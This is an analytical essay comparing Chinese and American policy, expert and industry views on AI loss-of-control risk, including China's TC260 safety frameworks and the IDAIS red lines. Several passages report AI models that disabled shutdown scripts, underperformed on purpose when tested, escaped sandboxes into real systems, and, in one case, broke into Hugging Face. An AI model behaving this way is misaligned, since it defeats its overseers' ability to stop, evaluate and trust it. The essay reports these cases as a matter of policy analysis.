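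The official English version is firmer than the Chinese. It says "there is a risk" of all this happening, whereas the Chinese text, as Reuters paraphrased it, says only that nobody can rule it out.

Another passage suggests that the drafters had read American policy closely. They warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Biden's order used the same four verbs in the same sequence. China's list of risks may therefore reflect how AI risk is described internationally as well as fears that arose in Beijing.

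Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) calls the second edition of TC260's framework a standards roadmap, because the committee uses the framework to plan formal technical standards. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 had published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out that edition. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* highlighted frontier risks in such plans. Ten days after the second edition came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. By October 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer, some standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect, though labels address deepfakes and not systems that copy themselves.

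TC260 added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to that second edition, along with an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. People would make the final decision at critical stages, and there would be circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 also called for international guidelines on catastrophic risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites that call as evidence that China recognises the danger of runaway systems as well as weapons misuse.

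The committee published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The main changes across the three editions are these:

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from control | A possible future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | A similar AI, after a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence | Current models that refuse shutdown, hide their abilities and break into outside systems |
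| Accelerating progress | A passing mention of fast development | The leap, as something that might happen | A self-accelerating trend that has already appeared |
| Principle on control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same principle, naming agents' behaviour as a leading risk |

The most important change in 3.0 is the shift from future scenarios to current behaviour. TC260 now lists deviation from expected behaviour among the flaws of models themselves, alongside hallucination and weak safety training. It says a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and resources without approval, evade safeguards, deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. A box of examples, credited to industry reports, describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed badly on purpose once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of isolation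 and into real systems to raise their scores.

The last example in the box closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though the box names no companies. The committee's most concrete account of loss of control therefore seems to be based partly on American companies' disclosures about their own models. Such disclosures give Beijing less reason to dismiss the danger as speculation, though its officials can also regard it as an American problem.

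The preface to 3.0 also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency of this kind, whereas 2.0 described the leap as something that might happen one day. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control, which is a mild response and places no duty on anyone.

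Version 1.0 called for prompt action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, the list also included threats to human survival and development. In both versions, TC260's first priority is to promote AI innovation.

In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi spoke of "inherent" and "secondary" risks, and Rebecca Arcesati wondered whether "inherent" referred to misalignment. TC260 uses the same two terms in its classification. In version 3.0, inherent risks include models that deceive their evaluators, but also biased data, faulty chips and foreign export controls, while escape from human control is among the secondary risks. Xi therefore seems to have been using the regulator's standard classification, and we cannot tell from his wording which danger he had in mind.

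### Washington after Biden

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty and removed the definition that mentioned AI evading human control. His replacement order, signed three days later, does not mention loss of control. Its stated policy is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that conflicted with the new policy, and he asked his advisers for a plan within 180 days.

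*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, touches on the risk of losing control of AI. It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The plan opens with a race for global dominance and attacks regulation at length. But it also says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes it hard to predict what a given system will do. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation.

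Among safety researchers, "AI control" means methods for keeping a system harmless even if it is trying to get round its overseers. The three officials did not define the term, and their main reason for the research is that the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. An official could support the programme without worrying about runaway AI, but the money would still go to much the same research that people worried about runaway AI want.

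Another section of America's AI Action Plan recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, working with the companies that build them. It names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and novel security vulnerabilities, but omits Biden's third example, evasion of human control. The closest the plan comes to that risk is a promise in its introduction to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". People who describe Washington as purely competitive leave these passages out, but the passages are recommendations, and nearly all the dangers they name involve people misusing AI.

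Three days after the American plan, China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for risk testing, more spending on safety research, better interpretability and shared information about threats. It lists "safety and controllability" among its guiding principles. Like the 2023 initiative, it is a non-binding diplomatic text, and it has no passage on AI escaping its makers' control. The American plan was more specific about the technical problem of controlling a model.

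The closest American counterpart to TC260's catalogue is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* quotes the framework's list of practical safety measures, which includes "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems". Trump's advisers asked NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, but did not ask it to delete human oversight.

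The administration's wording changed again in 2026, when it issued an order on testing models and adopted the term "super intelligence". On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. How much the accord helps prevent loss of control will depend on what the auditors look for, which could range from self-replicating systems to stolen passwords.

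The White House's account of Xi's visit that month also uses the term "super intelligence". *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Researchers use "superintelligence" for machines that far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Trump's staff apply it to advanced AI in general, so their use of the term doesn't prove that they fear such machines.

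### The China Media Project's objection

Alex Colville set out the main case against taking Chinese safety language at face value in a July 2025 article for the China Media Project. He thought Western researchers were mistaking the language of political control for a shared fear of dangerous AI. One example was Sheehan's view that the meaning of *anquan* was widening. Another was the claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The third was Singer's finding of a "surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers in the safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

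Colville's main evidence was the March 2025 standard for chatbots, but he also examined sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to write. According to these questions, a safe model must recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism. He then asked three Chinese models, in English, for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models only praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's suggested several programmes, including some sponsored by the government.

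He was right about the standard and about what a company must prove before it launches a chatbot in China. But he did not discuss the runaway scenario in TC260's first framework, which was ten months old by then, and the second and third editions came out later. His objection is more useful for judging passages one at a time than for judging them all together. For each sentence about AI safety, we can ask whether it would still make sense if the writer cared only about censorship or national security.

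Many official passages about AI safety and control don't clearly refer to the risk of losing control of AI. "Safe, reliable and controllable" could be a demand for obedient chatbots and domestic chips, and so could "safety and controllability" in the 2025 Action Plan. TC260's first framework (1.0) lists threats to "ideological security" among its risks, and both the first and third frameworks count foreign export controls as a safety risk. Even "loss of control" doesn't always mean that people lose control of an AI system. In Framework 2.0, the phrase also covers terrorists obtaining knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In a passage of Framework 1.0 on uses such as self-driving cars, it means a malfunction after misuse or an attack.

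The test is inconclusive for some texts. The Third Plenum clause fits disaster prevention better than censorship, but it could also be read as being about security. The promise made in 2021 and 2023 to keep AI under human control is about people and machines, but a writer could make it without imagining that a machine might resist. The "one-click control" in Framework 2.0 could be used by a censor who wants to take a chatbot offline or by an engineer dealing with a rogue agent.

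Other passages are clearly about technical control rather than censorship. They describe a machine that copies itself and competes with people for power, and a model that disables its own shutdown script. In the box on such behaviour in version 3.0, TC260 warns of new challenges to "controllability" (*kekong*) and to the ability to interrupt a system, where *kekong* can only mean technical control. The worry about self-accelerating progress also goes beyond censorship, since censors have no special reason to care whether AI improves itself.

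Commentary for Chinese readers supports this interpretation. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. He included humanity's survival, although listing it last may suggest that it is a lower priority.

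Samm Sacks of the think tank New America made a similar case in a November 2026 newspaper column, which *Al Bayan* published in Arabic. She accepts that party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, but she also points to a September report on frontier risks that is linked to China's internet regulator. The report covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence and recommends evaluating systems before release. She writes that a reader could, at first glance, take it for an American or European safety memo.

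Colville's remaining objection is about priorities, and it is strong. The desire to control political content has driven China's binding AI rules, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue, though they disagree with him about the wider trend. They also doubt that this concern is separate from the fear of losing control of AI, since AI that escaped human control would also have escaped the party's control. A government obsessed with political control might therefore fear runaway AI more.

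By the same test, the NIST framework's shutdown language addresses loss of control, as did Biden's clause on evading human control, which is no longer in force. The Action Plan's research on "control" could be about dependable weapons, and its evaluations of frontier models are about hostile users. Colville warned against reading a shared fear into Chinese security language. Readers of American documents since 2025 may make the opposite mistake and overlook concern about losing control, because officials who avoid the word "safety" have sometimes kept part of its substance under "national security".

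### Who writes the words

Even passages that pass the test show only what their drafters think. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) credits the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework to research bodies and companies that TC260 brought together, including two institutes close to the internet regulator. The 2.0 edition acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors. A committee like this can include a scenario because one persuasive specialist asked for it and nobody senior objected.

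These expert committees and the leadership have borrowed each other's wording. The experts used the phrase about human control before Xi did, and TC260 adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi publicly used similar words about AI in a speech in Shanghai. In version 3.0, the committee then copied a sentence from that speech, on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost word for word. Xi's speech gave the experts' language political weight, but once drafters start quoting him, their documents are no longer independent evidence of concern.

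Official publicity for version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework varied with the audience. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report for Chinese viewers, covered compliance testing, polluted training data and hidden backdoors in open-source software, but did not mention loss of control. In another state television interview, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law gave more attention to AI agents, whose actions can now affect the physical world. He said that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators may use it as a standard when judging a company.

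Chinese officials give priority to keeping AI under control when they address foreign audiences. The day after the release, a foreign ministry spokesman who was asked about warnings from American AI researchers called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and cited the new framework, as PTI reported in *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke says she thinks TC260 clearly aimed the English edition at Western readers.

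She may be right about the translation, but the Chinese text contains the same warnings. Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and a week later China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations. The third edition also came out during cybersecurity week.

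The framework's lack of legal force matters more than its audience. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao notes that TC260 now asks developers to check safety during training, when a dangerous ability might first appear. The framework does not give outside evaluators the right to be in the laboratory during these checks.

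A risk's inclusion in the catalogue doesn't show how highly anyone ranks it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable AI might escape control, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. In May 2026, Sheehan told ChinaTalk in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it.

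American documents have a similar problem, though it is easier to tell who wrote them. Trump's advisers wrote the passages on interpretability and control in the 2025 Action Plan. His own order, issued six months earlier, covered neither subject.

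## What scientists, official advisers and company heads say

Some of China's most respected AI scientists, several of whom advise the government, have said publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Xi Jinping has not said this. Chinese company heads rarely mention the danger, while in the United States a few company heads warn about it more loudly than almost anyone else in public life.

### Chinese scientists and their routes into policy

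Andrew Yao has the most prestige. Born in China, he spent thirty years at leading American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2004 he returned to join Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he set up a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that Yao began to mention AI safety in talks around 2020 and spoke of it more urgently in 2023. In October 2023, he and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned in a joint paper of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

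Yao's tone varies with the occasion. According to MIRI, he said in mid-2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports milder remarks during the World AI Conference that July, when he attributed the fear of uncontrollable AI to other experts and said that people everywhere could live better if governments managed safety well.

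Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, also signed the October 2023 paper. His influence is the easiest to trace, because he chaired the science ministry committee, and Xi later borrowed the committee's 2021 phrase about human control.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the bluntest of the group. He told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and, as MIRI quotes him, that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He has also signed a call to pause the largest AI experiments. Much of his known advisory work is international, including a seat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, so his views are a less certain guide to what Chinese ministries hear. But he, Yao and Xue all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, Beijing's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

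Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua, so he has standing in industry as well as science. He and Yao were senior advisers to the international scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned.

Zhou Bowen directs the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, and previously spent more than a decade at IBM and ran AI at the online retailer JD.com. In July 2024 he called for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. He has since proposed that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the 45-degree line they would make on a graph. Logogram credits his laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, but finds that the training of a model Zhou presents as safe by design does not differ fundamentally from the usual methods.

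Zhou's laboratory has also supplied language to Chinese diplomacy. In July 2024 it published a report with influential policy advisers that described AI safety research as a global public good, meaning something that governments should pay for and share. Tsinghua CISS later surveyed how different powers talk about AI risk, and presented "AI safety is a global public good" as China's own position and one that challenges Western dominance.

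Gao Wen had more direct access to the leadership than any of these people. He directs a major AI laboratory, sits on several high-level advisory bodies, and gave the lecture at the Politburo's 2018 session on AI. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), describing a system that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human abilities. He and his co-authors argued that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". But at the 2024 World AI Conference he described AGI as a distant possibility.

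A scientist can consistently believe both that self-improving AI would be disastrous and that nobody will build it for decades. An official who accepted both points would probably approve some research and move on to other matters. The paper also seems to have had seven authors, so it is weaker evidence of Gao's own views than the quotation suggests. Logogram, discussing what appears to be the same paper, found it confused. In one passage the authors propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, and a paragraph later they call this extremely difficult.

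Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, has been clearer. According to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, he warned at the World AI Conference three months later that AI which improves itself could escape control. Despite Helen Toner's doubts about his field, the warning shows that he knew the argument, though not that he put it to Xi.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

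Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. At each session, scientists and policy experts from China and the West meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, organises the sessions. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own record, covers the first four, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

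| Session | Main danger | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier development | Joint action on research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines that no AI may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Artificial general intelligence | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification |
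| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Mandatory testing, verifiable red lines, safer designs |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks using AI | Protection of infrastructure, stronger safeguards, better testing |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most precise demands. It says that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It would also forbid systems that seek undue power, deceive their makers, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asked developers to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross those lines.

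The scientists' earlier warnings were predictions, but in Shanghai in 2025 they wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts, and they gave examples.

The London statement is mostly about misuse. Its signatories expected that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They said the cyber threat should serve as a warning of broader challenges, including loss of control. The change in focus may reflect that year's choice of theme more than any decline in concern about loss of control, since both governments already recognise hostile hackers as a danger.

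After the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and the organisers have an interest in reporting it, but the meetings do show that people in government heard the case for red lines from scientists they respect. None of the five sessions took place in the United States, so they provide no comparison with Washington.

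Few signatories have come from companies. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, along with Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Nobody then working at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of the first three statements.

### Chinese doubters and quiet founders

Many people in Chinese technology do not share the scientists' alarm. Jie Cai, who works on AI safety at Tsinghua, told *The New York Times* that people in the industry often ignore discussions of such risks because they think AI is at a very early stage, and that they focus mainly on capability and innovation. Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the *Times* report, adds that Chinese technology circles and media widely regard talk of doom as "marketing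 of fear", a way for American companies to slow their Asian rivals. Tsinghua CISS makes a more academic version of this complaint, saying that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

Others reject the reasoning as well as the motive. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) accuses "AI doomers" of predicting human extinction on the basis of odd chatbot behaviour, and argues that chatbots only do what their makers programmed them to do. That is a poor description of modern systems, because their makers train them and often cannot predict the result.

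Liang Fang of Concordia AI gave the *Times* a cultural explanation: Chinese thought treats people and technology as parts of nature, so it has less room for the idea of a creation that turns on its maker, like Frankenstein's monster. Culture may affect how people talk about AI, but the scientists above grew up in the same culture. Logogram points out that Chinese researchers have also read the science fiction, and younger ones follow the debate on foreign social media.

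The founders' silence is harder to interpret because some of them want to build AGI, which American safety researchers fear. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, appeared devoted to achieving AGI. Alibaba publicly embraced AGI and superintelligence in autumn 2025, according to a notice from CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre. In January 2026, senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) summarises their subjects as relations with America, open and closed models, business models and the year ahead.

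These companies differ from the typical Chinese AI business. On a 2025 podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, the technology analyst Selina Xu said of most Chinese firms, "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit." She made an exception for a few, including DeepSeek. On the same podcast, Sheehan said that OpenAI and Anthropic started out believing that superintelligence might bring almost unlimited benefits or kill everyone. DeepSeek appears to have adopted the American companies' ambition without their public warnings about the danger.

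Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Thompson also interviewed, has a plausible explanation. He thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then borrow the solutions. If he is right, a founder could accept that the danger is real and still think that dealing with it is someone else's job.

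Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, came close to saying this in 2026. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace", he said, so that they could "also feel the risks" (quoted by Thorbecke from a Reuters report). He also acknowledged a need for balance. Xu did not deny the danger, but he treated it as one that a country faces once it reaches the frontier. Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese companies sped up.

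One Chinese company, Moonshot, may have reached that point already. According to the American company Frontier Security, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test.

DeepSeek's researchers have also written about such behaviour. In a recent paper co-written by Liang, they warn that what an agent does can be "untrustworthy". Liang's name on the paper is notable because he seldom speaks in public. But the word could describe an agent that deletes the wrong file as well as one that deceives its operator, and an engineer who wants customers to rely on agents has reason to worry about both.

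### The American side

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. At the end of 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. Hinton lives in Canada and holds no American office, so he influences Washington mainly through publicity. Yao is less famous abroad than Hinton but has more influence with the officials who write his country's policy.

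In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton, Bengio and Zeng Yi. According to a press report reposted by the website techyes, the drafters kept the text short to avoid disagreement. A signature therefore doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, or what they would do to prevent it.

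Altman's position on regulation shifted as the politics in Washington changed. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) contrasts this statement with the silence of Chinese founders. In May 2023 Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, when a different president was in office and Washington was talking about beating China, he told another Senate committee that a heavy system of prior approval would be disastrous.

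Amodei has been more consistent. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI would turn out very badly at 25 per cent, and a year later he published an essay calling for slower development. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Lawyers include a wide range of risks in such documents to protect companies from lawsuits, though few companies have had to consider including this one.

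Other American executives and investors reject the whole idea. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the belief that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is a machine with no more wish to live than a toaster. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has called such fears preposterous. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Another backer was Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement two years earlier.

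David Sacks brought the investors' view into the White House when he became Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Chinese sceptics make nearly the same charge, but say the victims are Chinese. Elon Musk, who has warned about AI for years, also joined the administration in 2025, but his job was to cut spending.

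Members of Congress were divided in 2026. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi and proposed a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium. Johnson's opinion was the better guide to what Congress would do, because he largely controls what the House votes on, while Sanders is in the Senate minority.

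### Chan's argument and the WIRED report

In a September 2026 essay in *The New York Times*, Chan argues that existential risk is not central to Chinese AI policy "nor a part of Chinese tech culture". He attributes this difference between China and the United States to computing power. American companies have plenty of it and think self-improving AI may soon take off. Chinese companies are also working on self-improvement, but they think a takeoff is far away because they have fewer chips and are making slower progress. Chinese policymakers focus instead on supply chains and on spreading AI through the economy.

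The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay the same month that supports Chan's view. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Chen's first concern is deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability, and his second is cyberattacks. He does not mention human extinction.

Three months earlier, WIRED had reported alarm among researchers at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Spider's Web's *Świat czeka na katastrofę AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a Polish account of that report, opens with a warning from Stephen Casper, an American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took part by video. He said AI must not have a "Chernobyl moment", a disaster that would destroy public trust in it for years. Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese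 researcher named in the account, expected AI to help cybercriminals more than defenders in the near term. Participants considered criminal use of AI a far more likely danger than a machine rebellion.

Chan and WIRED largely describe different people. Chan writes about political leaders and company founders, whereas WIRED's reporters went to a scientific conference. Their accounts also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Chan puts cybersecurity first among the large-scale AI threats that Beijing has begun to take seriously, and cybersecurity was also what the conference participants feared most. He also acknowledges that runaway AI is getting attention at higher levels of government, and that Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face.

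The scientists Chan leaves out are better evidence against him. Yao, Zeng and Zheng have all warned of the kind of danger he considers marginal in China, and government officials listen to at least two of them. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu have signed statements about it, so the companies are not unanimous either. "Tech culture" is therefore too broad a term for what Chan shows, though these cases do not refute his claim about the centre of Chinese policy.

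According to the WIRED report, an unnamed representative of a leading Chinese AI company said that security concerns were one reason some of the country's most advanced models were no longer open source. This is some evidence that companies might give up openness for security, but the speaker was anonymous, and companies also have commercial reasons to stop giving away their best models.

### Whom foreigners quote

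The Chinese scientists best known abroad are mostly those who want to talk to foreigners. The signatory lists for the first three IDAIS sessions include 17 people based in China. Four of them signed every time: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman. Two other signatories had also led BAAI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that BAAI co-hosted the Beijing session with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the Western safety group FAR.AI. A journalist who quotes five Chinese signatories may therefore be quoting a few friends and colleagues who already agree.

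Visits to companies have a similar problem. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a member of a foreign delegation warns that the people at each lab were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". A Beijing newspaper then cited the trip as proof that foreign experts admired Chinese innovation.

Language also limits whom outsiders hear. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) observed that Chinese media quickly translate interviews with Altman, Bengio or Russell, but English speakers seldom read Chinese public intellectuals on AI. This can make outsiders underestimate Chinese concern. In June 2025 the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a House committee that he suspected China had "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks. Logogram quotes him as an example of what people assume when they don't read Chinese.

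Logogram also offers the best evidence against the suspicion that these scientists are performing for foreigners. Most of the statements it collected come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not publicized abroad. It suggests that some experts may still talk about safety to look farsighted, and one way to check is to see how they spend their budgets. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, signed the 2023 call for a pause and has said that society should invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development. Yet BAAI itself has produced little safety research, while Zhou's laboratory has produced a great deal.

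Censorship, by contrast, makes concern about AI in China look weaker than it is. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes and that state media compared people worried about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites. The reporters suggest that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of economic growth. Eminent professors can evidently still speak about extinction, but a founder who needs licences and state customers has more to lose by doing so.

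Gao and Zheng, the Politburo's two lecturers on AI, are not listed as signatories of the first three dialogues. Their views therefore offer a small check on those of the scientists foreigners favour, but Gao's doubts and Zheng's warning support different conclusions.

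## Studies that compare texts and survey experts

Individual quotations prove little about the gap in concern between the two countries, because each has both alarmed and unconcerned public figures. A few researchers have compared American and Chinese statements and documents more systematically, and others have surveyed AI experts. Both direct comparisons use material from before August 2024, and neither found China more worried about loss of control than the United States.

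### Two comparisons with material from 2024

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by policymakers and experts in both countries. They began the Chinese search with 通用人工智能, the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", and it led them to other keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and senior scholars who advise them. For the US, they looked mainly for policymakers' statements and for testimony to government bodies. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

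They concluded that experts in both countries worry about AGI, AI that improves itself explosively, and AI that escapes human control. Their method made this result almost certain, because they kept only statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats. They acknowledge that their approach is subjective and not comprehensive. The collection proves that some experts in both countries hold these views, but it can't show how common the views are.

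The Chinese and American passages that Wasil and Durgin quote in their section on safety and security differ more in who is speaking than in the opinions expressed. Four of the seven Chinese passages come from scholars and three from a single TC260 standard, so none comes from a politician. Three of the five American passages come from members of Congress, and the other two come from Senate testimony by Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. The study's search rules explain part of this contrast, but the passages show that some elected Americans were discussing AGI under their own names by mid-2024.

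In a standard from early 2024, about six months before its first AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 told providers to be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The other two passages from the standard deal with prompts that contain "unhealthy" information and with content that violates socialist values. An analyst could therefore quote the standard to argue either that Chinese regulators fear runaway AI or that they mostly fear free speech.

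Keyword searches in Chinese can also return texts that aren't about AGI. A translator at CSET notes that Chinese writers who use 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") usually mean broadly capable, "general purpose" AI, not a machine that resembles human thought. An automated count of the phrase would therefore greatly exaggerate how much Chinese officials talk about AGI. Wasil and Durgin read the texts they found, so they could discard irrelevant results.

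The more rigorous comparison is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and finished the analysis that June. The set includes laws, standards, and company white papers and technical reports for new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line in the original and labelled every relevant passage by the risk or type of governance it discussed. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country says to its own people, which removes much of the suspicion that Beijing's safety language is only for foreigners.

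They then judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic, and found strong agreement on transparency and reliability, weak agreement on privacy, and moderate agreement on the other risks. They placed loss of control under "dangerous capabilities", together with cyberattacks, persuasion and weapons of mass destruction. They found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, but judged these to be "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

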